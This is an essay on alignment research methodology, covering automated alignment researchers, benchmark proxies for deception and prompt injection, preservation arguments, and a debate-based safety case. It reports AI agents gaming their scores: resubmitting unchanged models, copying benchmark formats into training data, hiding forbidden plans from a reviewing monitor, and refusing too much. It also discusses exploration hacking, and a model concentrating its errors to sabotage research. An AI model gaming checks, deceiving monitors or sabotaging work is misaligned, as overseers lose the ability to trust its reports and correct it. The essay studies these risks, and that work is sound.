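This case is therefore evidence against judging a tool only by its own measurements. It is also evidence against tool-led research, to the extent that researchers who start from a tool tend to judge it this way. In this case, a large part of a field did so for about a year. A group would avoid most of the problem by setting an outside task and a simple baseline before it starts improving its tool.

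SAE researchers could correct themselves because they had thousands of labelled harmful requests to test on. Nobody has such a collection for deception by future systems. A model with a trained-in objective, like the one Marks and colleagues built, may not closely resemble those systems.

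## Does automated research strengthen the case?

Researchers spent about a year reducing the reconstruction error of SAEs before they learned that this did little for other tasks. AI agents can now run that kind of cycle in days, proposing a method, training a model, reading the score and trying again. AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. In both cases, a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Tool-led researchers try to turn parts of the alignment problem into tasks that can be checked this way, so automated research should strengthen their case, provided that those parts matter.

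### Ten failures turned into scores

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early trial in which copies of Claude looked for ways to let a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. According to The Decoder, two people recovered 23% of the stronger model's potential in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% in five more days, for about $18,000, but the results did not carry over to production.

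For Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measured. They paired each failure with an open model of two to seven billion parameters that still had plenty of room to improve.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed:

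closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the results on each benchmark, so uneven progress lowers it. If a method closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

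Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature and each other's results, described each new method in a short paper, and trained the model for about half an hour. They knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. Another copy of Claude read their code and blocked any method that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model.

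| Failure | What the benchmarks test | Gap closed | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Giving answers that a known reward favours, or tampering with a grading rubric | 96% | Loopholes the model has to find for itself |
| Deception | Contradicting, under pressure, what the model says in a neutral setting | 82% | Planned deception, and misleading with true statements |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in text the model is processing | 79% | Attackers who adapt to the trained model |
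| Jailbreaks | Complying with harmful requests disguised in three ways | 67% | Disguises nobody has invented yet |
| Social bias | Gender and race stereotypes in letters, biographies and similar texts | 60% | Biased decisions, such as whom to hire |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it doesn't belong | 57% | Working out private facts nobody supplied |
| Power seeking | Harmful or power-grabbing choices, mostly in text games | 41% | A system that hides its pursuit of power |
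| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied document doesn't support | 40% | Inventing facts when there is no document |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when the model is likely to be wrong | 39% | Confidence about questions nobody can grade |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's beliefs or flattering them | 26% | Deference that builds up over months of use |

Each score is a proxy for a larger problem. An honest system would presumably do well on the deception benchmarks, but a dishonest one might too. These benchmarks come closer to measuring deception than a list of false sentences would, because they compare what a model says under pressure with what it says without it. But a system that told the same lie in both settings would pass. Gemma-2-2B, the small model in this test, may abandon a fact because someone offers it a tip, which is very different from planning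 to deceive someone.

### What carried over to unseen tests

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For prompt injection, the new benchmark moved to a setting where the model uses tools. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then tested the models with Petri, a program that uses AI to invent adversarial conversations and judge the replies. The trained models behaved better for almost every failure and conversation length.

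For two failures, the researchers also checked whether a better benchmark score meant a better Petri score. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method's rank by benchmark score | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking, with little or none above that. Chen and colleagues had too few methods to tell whether the improvement stops or just slows down. But an agent that kept optimizing the benchmarks past this point could report steady progress while the model became hardly any safer in conversation.

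The agents also outscored people. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while ideas from six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each run of the agents kept the best of about 150 attempts.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues gave some agents a human researcher's idea to start from, and those agents did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. When five agents working on jailbreaks started from five different human ideas, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. The starting method hardly mattered in these experiments, which were cheap to run and had a clear score.

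The choice of benchmarks mattered much more. One team of agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of the gap on it, but the resulting method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third. Three teams that each optimized one jailbreak benchmark also produced methods that failed to generalize, with an average change close to zero on the tests they hadn't optimized. The results were therefore general in large part because people had picked several dissimilar benchmarks for each failure.

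### Where the agents exploited the score

A model can look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues set a limit on this in the single-benchmark jailbreak runs. On one benchmark, methods that broke the limit closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that respected it. Similarly, when twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model against ten kinds of failure at once, the best permitted method scored 21.6 and the best method overall scored 48.0. Every method that scored between them refused too much.

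The check for lost abilities was looser. It rejected a method only when the loss was clearly larger than chance would explain, which at these sample sizes meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following exact instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Anthropic's summary says the fixes improve benchmark scores without degrading capabilities, but the check can rule out only large losses.

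A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or hid the nature of a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 attempts ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they often stated their intentions, so it would probably catch fewer agents that did not.

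In the most ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, using about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But in this trial Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an unseen test.

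### What a precise statement buys in mathematics

A mathematician can avoid most of these problems by writing the question in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) highlights the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard method does. Later that month, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson,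 *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the October results took an average of three hours of computing each, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000 per result. A specialist could spend a career on one such problem. If someone can state part of the alignment problem as precisely as these problems, it now costs very little to try to solve it.

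Stating a problem precisely doesn't guarantee that AI can make progress on it, though. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on about 9% of them. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) points out that none of the October results brings anyone closer to settling P versus NP. After the Riemann proof, the same blog's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) told new readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon.

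People also have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant, because Lean checks a proof against the theorem as someone has written it in Lean. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Even an accurate statement of a problem can omit what made it useful. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation quickly if it could consult the right oracle, or black box. The new proof shows that it could. Aaronson thinks this might have consequences for decoding the radiation from black holes, but only if someone could construct the oracle efficiently, and the proof doesn't show how to do that.

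### Formal problems from alignment

AI has settled at least one conjecture that came out of alignment research. If a computation starts from a random input, one can estimate its average output by running it on many random inputs. ARC's matching sampling principle is that one can always do at least as well by working from the computation's structure. ARC's challenge to deduce the accuracy of a 432-parameter network is a small example.

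ARC had also conjectured that one can always do strictly better than sampling. With *n* samples, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC hoped to find estimators whose squared errors shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) presents such estimators for several kinds of problem. But an internal OpenAI model, working with ARC, found a counterexample to the general conjecture.

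Tool-led researchers want this kind of correction because it lets ARC stop looking for a speedup that works everywhere. But the original principle has not been refuted, and the counterexample doesn't show whether such estimators would help anyone align a model.

ARC's no-coincidence conjecture is closer to the foundations of its programme. It concerns reversible circuits, which scramble strings of 3*n* bits so that no two inputs give the same output. When *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit should turn about a thousand of them into outputs that also end in ten zeros. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if a random circuit did this for none of them. The conjecture is that every circuit with this property has an explanation that a fast program can check. For each such circuit, some reasonably short piece of advice would make the program accept it, while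 for 99% of random circuits no advice would. If surprising behaviour always has an explanation of this kind, ARC has some reason to look for explanations of what neural networks do.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows how an extra assumption would strengthen the conjecture, but nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture itself. Doing so might not settle what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to know. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* explains that ARC isn't committed to this version of the conjecture. ARC had already changed the formulation to fix problems with earlier ones, and would change it again if a clever checking program made the conjecture trivially true. An AI system that found such a program would have proved the conjecture without showing that surprising behaviour has an explanation.

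There seems to be no comparable result yet for the debate problems listed by the UK AI Security Institute. The problem of mistakes shared by human judges can't yet be given to a theorem prover, because someone first has to decide how to represent such mistakes mathematically.

### Research without a clear score

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Their agents mostly refined published techniques. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an earlier paper. In two further runs, agents could use only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. The best of these matched or beat the earlier methods on the benchmarks. In Petri conversations, though, the two new methods differed in a way the benchmark scores hadn't predicted. The one for power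 seeking was much safer than the earlier method, while the one for sycophancy was worse than the earlier method and barely better than the untrained model.

The agents also depended on fast experiments. Each training run took only about half an hour, so they could try hundreds of ideas. Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which methods will work, so that researchers can save the long runs for the most promising ones.

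### More solutions, or better judgement about them

One conclusion is that researchers should put more effort into stating precise subproblems. In the earlier break-even calculation, the simplified problem had a 0.5 chance of being solved and needed a 0.04 chance of carrying over. Even if it were certain to be solved, it would still need a 0.02 chance of carrying over. Automation helps more by letting researchers try many subproblems. If agents solve twenty, each with an independent 0.02 chance of carrying over, the chance that at least one does is about 0.33.

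The other conclusion follows if the twenty are not independent. Suppose all of them leave out systems that lie consistently. If they fail because of that omission, they fail together, and the joint chance stays close to 0.02. Benchmarks are likely to share such omissions, because people build them for failures they can already observe. Chen and colleagues contrast their ten failures with eliciting latent knowledge, which is much harder to score, and they acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark. The selection effect that pushed Alice out of the field would then grow stronger, since funders could buy a measurable improvement in a weekend.

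If agents sped up the solving of subproblems, judging which ones matter would take up most of the remaining time. Suppose solving a subproblem takes a year and checking its relevance takes two weeks. Checking is then about 4% of the work, but it rises to two thirds if agents cut the year to a week.

Both conclusions can be true, and the evidence so far supports the second at least as strongly as the first. In Anthropic's study, people contributed most by choosing benchmarks and setting limits on refusals. Agents may eventually take over some of that work. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test, but someone would still have to notice the failure first.

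In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which people can evaluate much as they evaluate other experimental science, from conceptual research, which includes working out which threats matter and whether an argument for safety holds. Neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle conceptual questions, and Carlsmith considers this research notably harder to evaluate. Judging a reduction is largely conceptual work. Carlsmith hopes that automating empirical research first will help people automate conceptual research safely.

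Critics object that this plan leaves the hard part to the AI. Wentworth's Carol also left the harder problems to future systems. Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated researchers are dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people's flawed judgement lets errors through. An agent might argue convincingly that a benchmark measures deception, and readers might miss the same flaw in the argument that the agent missed. Epoch AI could see that the models' claims were exaggerated because it had measured their results, but nobody has such a measurement for a conceptual argument.

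Defenders can reply that the AI doing the research needn't be superintelligent, so people have a better chance of checking its work than the work of the systems they ultimately want to align. Whether that chance is good enough depends on how hard the remaining problem is. In an August 2026 debate, which gustaf (2026) published in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

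Researchers could start to measure how well agents judge reductions. Chen and colleagues found it hard to foresee which single benchmark would lead to general improvements, but their experiments now answer that question for some benchmarks. Researchers could show agents a benchmark that is new to them and ask them to predict, before any training, whether progress on it would carry over to the others. Accurate predictions would be encouraging, though the test would cover only failures that somebody had already found a second way to measure.

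## How to check that a simplified problem still bears on the original

Human researchers already have to predict whether progress on one problem will carry over to another, usually with less evidence than a set of benchmarks would give. When they replace a hard problem with an easier one, they need a preservation argument, which is an explicit argument that the easier problem keeps what made the original matter.

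Safety cases have a standard place for preservation arguments. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety engineers start with a broad claim and break it into smaller ones until they have evidence for each. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation that also lets them replace a claim with one that is easier to support. They must then add a preservation argument, as a side-claim explaining why the easier claim captures the important parts of the original.

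### The procedure

Researchers and funders have proposed various checks on simplified problems, which fit together into six steps.

1. State the original problem without the tool's vocabulary. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* is a list of eight questions that the US defence research agency uses to assess proposed programmes. The first is what the applicants are trying to do, in "absolutely no jargon".
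2. State the simplified problem precisely enough for two people to agree on whether someone has solved it.
3. Say whether the simplified problem is sufficient for solving the original, a necessary part of it, a special case of it or only similar to it.
4. List what the simplification drops. This follows Irving's advice, in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, to be explicit about what each formal version of a problem captures and what it misses.
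5. Argue that success would still matter. Google DeepMind's test is whether succeeding at the task would change your mind about how close you are to the real goal. If it wouldn't, you need a different task.
6. Say in advance what finding would show that success doesn't matter, then look for it. Google DeepMind advises researchers to keep attacking their own proxy tasks by asking how the task could diverge from the goal, what they would miss by watching only its score, and what would happen on different data. The last question on DARPA's list similarly asks for mid-term and final "exams".

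The first step matters because two different problems can look identical when a researcher describes both in the language of the tool. For example, "find the direction in activation space that represents deception" could describe what an overseer needs or what a probe does with labelled sentences. The description "tell people when an AI system is trying to mislead them" fits only the overseer's need, and it doesn't assume that such a direction exists.

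### A lie detector that needs a confession

Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now" before it answers. Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 transcripts, of which 500 are dishonest, and 480 of those contain such an admission. A program that only searches for admissions, and never raises a false alarm, would classify 98% of the transcripts correctly.

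The original problem is to tell overseers when a capable AI system is trying to make them believe something false. The simplified problem, sorting these 1,000 transcripts, is at best a special case in which the system writes that it is about to deceive. It leaves out every system that doesn't write down its intentions. Overseers most need to catch those systems, because a system with a reason to deceive them also has a reason to hide it.

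The detector therefore fails at the fifth step. Raising its score from 98% to 100% would not be evidence that overseers were closer to catching a careful deceiver. The researcher could have discovered this in an afternoon by deleting the admissions and rerunning the detector. It would have missed all 500 lies, and its accuracy would have fallen to 50%.

The mistake is obvious in a keyword search. A probe trained on the same transcripts might also learn to respond to admissions, but this would be harder to notice.

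Repairing the benchmark is harder than finding the fault, because someone has to decide which transcripts contain lies, and an admission is the most convenient evidence. If researchers discard the transcripts with admissions, they lose the ones they can label most confidently. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are valuable but insufficient on their own. When proxy tasks are extremely limited, Google DeepMind usually recommends waiting for more capable models. That advice is hard to apply to deception, because more capable models may provide better examples but may also be better at hiding them.

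The same program could pass the check if its developers claimed less for it, for example by aiming only to catch AI systems that still write out their reasoning in readable language. According to *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning should do better than one that sees only its actions, as long as the written reasoning accurately reflects why the model acts as it does. The developers would then know to stop trusting their detector when the written reasoning is no longer accurate, and they could test for that separately.

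### A safety case built on debate

The UK AI Security Institute uses safety cases to choose research problems. In its 2025 agenda, its alignment team argues that researchers find it hard to tell which problems are critical, so they concentrate on those that are theoretically appealing or empirically tractable. The team proposes sketching the safety argument that a developer would eventually have to make, leaving gaps where nobody has the evidence, and recruiting people who know how to fill them. Specialists can then begin with their own tools, and the sketch already shows where their results would fit.

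Buhl and colleagues wrote such a sketch for debate. They imagine an AI company using a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. To prevent this, the developers train it through debate and keep training it this way while they use it.

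The original problem is to show that the agent will not cause egregious harm on its own initiative, even though it could. Buhl and colleagues replace this with showing that the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε of cases. They do this in two stages, first replacing avoiding harm with being honest, and then replacing being honest with being correct. Both stages lose something. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debate might not catch misleading truths, and they list how much honesty contributes to alignment as an open problem.

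Four claims set out the conditions under which correctness is meant to be sufficient for safety. Each claim has a gap that can be turned into a narrower question.

| Claim | Main gap | Question | Who might answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the game well | It may avoid strategies that would earn more reward | How can developers tell whether training has missed a better strategy? | Learning theorists and interpretability researchers |
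| The game rewards correct answers | Some false arguments are too hard to refute, and judges share biases | Which rules still work with limited debaters and fallible judges? | Complexity theorists and cognitive scientists |
| The agent's behaviour stays similar in deployment | It may meet new situations, or have behaved well only during training | How often must developers retrain it to keep errors below ε? | Machine learning researchers |
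| Being right most of the time is enough | A few errors may do great harm together | How many bad actions would sabotage take, and could the agent coordinate them? | Security experts and game theorists |

The gap in the first claim is called exploration hacking. A debater might never try a strong counterargument, in order to keep training from reinforcing it or people from learning about it. To rule this out, developers only need evidence that the agent isn't passing up large rewards. They don't need to define scheming, which is a notoriously vague term. One proposed test is to freeze one debater and continue training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, the debater was probably already playing close to its best. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get robust evidence of this kind and call its absence a major gap.

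The second claim contains another substitution. Developers can't check directly whether the agent's answers are true, which is why they need debate. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary process called M, which would follow up every possible argument and counterargument and put each line of argument to a judge. M would take far too much work to run. A developer would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and then argue that M's answers are mostly true.

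Complexity theorists can work on the proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate partly for this purpose. But showing that M finds the truth requires a preservation argument, which a theorem about debate can't supply. M would fail if its judges shared a bias, and it could also fail if a debater used one word in two senses. For example, "tested" might mean "run once" in one part of an argument and "checked against every known attack" in another, and a judge who saw only one part at a time would not notice. Unlike cross-examination, prover-estimator debate can't prevent this.

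Developers could use questions with known answers to measure how often judges are wrong. UK AISI warns that questions people can easily check may also be unusually easy for debate and similar methods, so good results on them could hide the failures that matter. The list of what the simplification drops should therefore include questions that people can't easily check.

### A thousand errors in the wrong place

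The fourth claim leaves open which decisions the agent gets wrong, a gap that is easy to overlook because the error rate sounds low. If ε is 0.001 and the agent makes a million decisions, we should expect about 1,000 errors, and whether that is tolerable depends on which decisions they affect.

Suppose the agent makes those decisions in 100 runs of 10,000 each, and that sabotaging a run takes 30 bad actions. A run contains ten errors on average. If errors fall at random, the chance that a given run contains 30 or more is about one in four million. But an agent that controls its errors could make all 1,000 of them in one run and none in the other 99, and its average error rate would still be 0.001.

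UK AISI points out that learning theory usually treats failures as random, but that in the worst case for safety, a sufficiently advanced model chooses where they occur.

Buhl and colleagues protect against part of the danger. They assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, and argue that the agent still couldn't take enough bad actions in one run to sabotage the research. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder to spread a plan over several runs, and retraining should discourage a burst of errors. But they worry mainly about errors that the judges can't detect, which training can't discourage. The developer therefore needs a limit on errors in each run, as well as on average, and a reason to believe that errors in different runs can't combine.

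UK AISI presents this gap as a problem for interpretability, asking how researchers could ensure that the errors left after training have no structure that a system could use against people's intentions. Its alignment team also proposes work on "unexploitable search". When a request has many acceptable answers, a model could pick the one that makes a later attack easier. This work aims to prevent that by choosing among the acceptable answers with the right kind of randomness.

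Even if researchers fill all four gaps, the argument covers only low-stakes uses. Buhl and colleagues call a use low-stakes if the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Helping with a research paper might meet this condition, but controlling a weapon would not, because one decision could do too much harm.

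Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet it either. They argue that success would still matter because early human-level systems, used carefully, could do much of the alignment research needed for later ones. This part of their preservation argument depends heavily on the plan to automate alignment research.

They conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques. It still does better on the check than the lie detector, because a critic can point to the claim that would fail and a specialist can see what result would help. For example, a proof that debate approximates M would clearly be progress on the second claim without narrowing the gap in the fourth.

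### Why the argument should come first

A researcher with a promising tool may want to get it working before writing a preservation argument. Whether this is sensible depends on how long each task takes and how likely each is to fail.

Suppose that the tool work takes three months and succeeds 90% of the time. Writing a convincing preservation argument takes one month and succeeds 20% of the time. The project needs both, and the researcher abandons it if the first one fails. The expected times are:

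- tool first: 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 months
- argument first: 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 months

The project has an 18% chance of succeeding either way. Starting with the argument saves time because the argument usually fails, and the researcher can then skip three months of work.

The general rule is to start with the task that will reveal most, per week of work, about whether the project can succeed. This is often the hardest part, but a slow task can be worth postponing even if it is likely to fail. In this example, doing the tool work first would make sense only if the argument took more than 24 months.

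*Focus on the Hardest Part First* applies similar reasoning to alignment. If a plan requires solving problems A, B and C, and C may be impossible, then time spent on A may be wasted. The post warns that this is especially likely when A gives quick feedback, because the researcher constantly feels they are making progress. It makes an exception for work on A that helps with C or shows whether C can be solved.

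A commenter replied with the example of a company that matches parents with childcare. The company has to attract the right number of parents and providers in each area, vet the providers, and keep a calendar that is always available and up to date. Computer scientists have proved that no system can guarantee both when part of the network loses its connection. The commenter argued that the company should leave that problem alone because a calendar that is occasionally out of date is good enough. The post's author answered that a business can make money from partial solutions, whereas a solution to alignment needs all its parts. They disagreed about whether partial solutions add up, which is also the difference between Basinland and Adversaria.

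The calculation favors the author's view because it assumes that the project needs both parts. It also assumes that the tool work teaches the researcher nothing about the preservation argument. This second assumption was false for debate, where trials with people showed how serious obfuscated arguments were. It may therefore be worth trying out the tool for a few days before the month of writing, just as it may be worth sketching the argument for a few days before three months of tool work.

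Researchers can sometimes test whether a simplified problem bears on the original before they have a working tool, by simulating a perfect one. Suppose someone wants to build a probe that helps auditors find a model's hidden goals. They could train a model to lie about a goal they have chosen, then compare auditors who are given a correct label for each of its statements with auditors who aren't. If the labels don't help auditors find more hidden goals, a better probe is unlikely to help either. If they do, the researcher has some evidence for the preservation argument and an idea of how much a perfect probe would help.

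### Disputed problems and early definitions

The procedure begins with a statement of the original problem, but researchers disagree about what that problem is, including whose wishes an AI system should follow and which dangers matter most. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* acknowledges that such disagreements can easily block progress, but points out that a discipline's tools often work for many versions of the problem.

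A researcher can make the check more informative by writing down two or three versions of the original problem and seeing which ones the preservation argument holds for. A method that reveals what a system believes might help both someone who fears deliberate deception and someone who fears honest mistakes. The detector of admissions would help only the first, and only if the deceiver is careless. If an argument holds for just one disputed version, readers who reject that version know they can ignore the result.

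A more serious objection is that stating a problem precisely can commit researchers to the wrong concepts. A commenter on UK AISI's agenda argued that some concepts, such as systematic human error, are too large to define first and apply later. In a detailed enough model of a person, almost every error is systematic, so a full definition would require much of the understanding that alignment researchers are trying to reach. The commenter suggested that such concepts may have to develop gradually or come from other learned systems.

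UK AISI's team replied that it could avoid a full definition. It would assume that people are wrong about some unknown fraction of questions, then look for a protocol that reports uncertainty whenever the answer could change depending on which questions those are. This is still a large assumption about people, but nobody has to list people's biases in advance. The approach works for this example because the protocol depends only on how common errors are. Researchers may not find a similar way around every vague concept.

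Researchers can at least treat their definitions as provisional. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes a proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards, because engineers are supposed to revise a safety case as a system changes. Alignment researchers need the same freedom to revise their statement of a problem. They might revise it to suit their results, so they should keep the earlier versions and explain each change.

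### Arguments written to justify a decision

Someone who wants to continue a project can nearly always write a paragraph about why it matters. Wentworth expected Carol, his imaginary researcher, to find a new reason whenever someone refuted the old one. She might simply fill in a six-question form with those same kinds of reasons.

In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan, even though it had a safety case. In his report on the accident, Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers (quoted in Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). He concluded that a properly prepared one would have prevented the loss. Hawkins lists three common failings: engineers look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached, write the safety case after finishing the system, and treat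 it as paperwork.

Feakins and colleagues see a similar danger in AI safety cases, many of which concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. They compare this with aircraft engines, which engineers trust because of decisions they made throughout development, with tests as only one part of the argument. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most safety cases, since its central evidence concerns how developers train the agent. But the comparison applies directly to a researcher who finishes the tool work and only then explains why it bears on alignment.

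Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the format may do harm because it puts researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". A reader of Greenblatt's post doubted that calling the document a risk report would change much. Both could be right if the important factor is whether anyone is assigned to find faults.

Hawkins's remedy is to look for challenges each time an engineer breaks a claim into smaller ones, before going any further. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a deceptive transcript that the lie detector missed. An undercutting challenge shows that the argument doesn't support the claim, even if the claim is true. An example would be finding that the detector's whole score came from admissions. Undercutting challenges are more useful here, because a good detector can miss one lie, but a score that depends on admissions is no evidence that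 it can catch careful deceivers.

Hawkins also recommends independent review, possibly at several points. The best reviewer for a preservation argument may be someone who uses a different tool. A complexity theorist might check every step of a proof about debate without asking whether judges prefer long answers, which a psychologist would probably ask first. Review also makes it harder to avoid the sixth step. A researcher who has told someone else which result would count against the project can't easily reinterpret that result later.

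### Work that could not have passed

Some valuable research would have failed this check. The people who improved machine translation, for example, could not have argued that their work would lead to ChatGPT. Research can succeed without a preservation argument, because a simplified problem can bear on the original before anyone can explain why.

The harm from rejecting such work depends on how often it happens. Suppose that 40% of simplified problems bear on the original, that a month of work produces a convincing argument for only half of them, and that nobody is convinced by a bad argument. The earlier figures still apply, because 20% of projects pass. In three years, a researcher who always starts with the argument can consider about 22 projects and will finish about four that bear on the original. A researcher who skips the argument can attempt 12 projects and will finish about 11, of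 which about four bear on the original.

The two researchers do equally well by that count, even though the first rejected half of the relevant projects. But the second has about seven irrelevant results and no way to tell them from the others. This may be acceptable in a field where users or experiments soon show which results are useful, but it is more dangerous in alignment, where a company might rely on one of the seven. If only 20% of simplified problems bear on the original, and the month of work identifies all of them, the first researcher still finishes about four relevant projects and the second about two.

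Researchers therefore shouldn't have to give a preservation argument for every project. Google DeepMind leaves room for curiosity-driven work within a time limit, and a researcher doing such work can answer the fifth question with "I don't know yet". They can report what they found, but they can't call it progress on the original problem until they have an argument that it is.

### What an outsider can check

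A funder or journalist who doesn't know the tool can still use much of the procedure. They can ask for the aim in plain language, ask who would care if the project succeeded, and check whether the researcher has named a result that would count as failure. DARPA's questions cover all three. The funder or journalist can also ask what the simplification leaves out. It is a bad sign if the researcher names nothing, because every simplification leaves something out.

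Outsiders can sometimes check a benchmark too. UK AISI wants researchers to build a benchmark for the quality of AI research advice and to show that its scores are uncorrelated with the general progress that comes from more computing power and standard training. An outsider could compare twenty models' published scores on an alignment benchmark with their scores on a general test of ability. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the alignment benchmark may mostly measure general ability, which companies will improve anyway. A low correlation is less informative, because a benchmark that measured only noise would also have one.

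The third and fifth steps are much harder for outsiders. To judge whether a proof about debate supports a claim about a trained agent, a reader needs to understand the proof, the training and how people would use the agent. Few people know all three well, and many of those who do have worked on debate themselves.

### Whether the checks work

Nobody has shown that these checks lead to better alignment research. The evidence is mostly researchers' reports of their own experience. Google DeepMind believes it would have learned faster about sparse autoencoders if it had used proxy tasks earlier. Buhl and colleagues say that writing their sketch clarified their thinking and gave them ideas that became the basis of the alignment section of UK AISI's research agenda. Both benefits are plausible, but neither group could compare its work with what it would have done otherwise.

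Safety cases have a much longer history, but the evidence for them is also weak. British regulators have long required them in defence, nuclear power and rail, yet *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) found very little research on whether safety cases make systems safer. The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and on interviews in which people described their own practice. Reports from successful large projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work on safety cases themselves, so they had no obvious motive to understate the evidence.

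They also explain why better evidence is hard to get. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, nobody builds the same railway twice for comparison, and the research would be slow and expensive. Habli and colleagues think the useful question is whether, and under what conditions, a safety case does more good than the same effort spent elsewhere. They don't conclude that safety cases fail.

Alignment researchers could run that comparison more easily than railway engineers, because many of their projects take only months. A funder could ask a random half of its applicants to write a preservation argument before they start, and give the other half the same time to test their method on a second, dissimilar benchmark. In Anthropic's study of automated researchers, testing of this second kind exposed methods that had improved only the score they were optimizing. After a year or two, reviewers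 who didn't know which group a project belonged to could judge whether it had changed direction early and whether its results held up on a task the researchers hadn't chosen.
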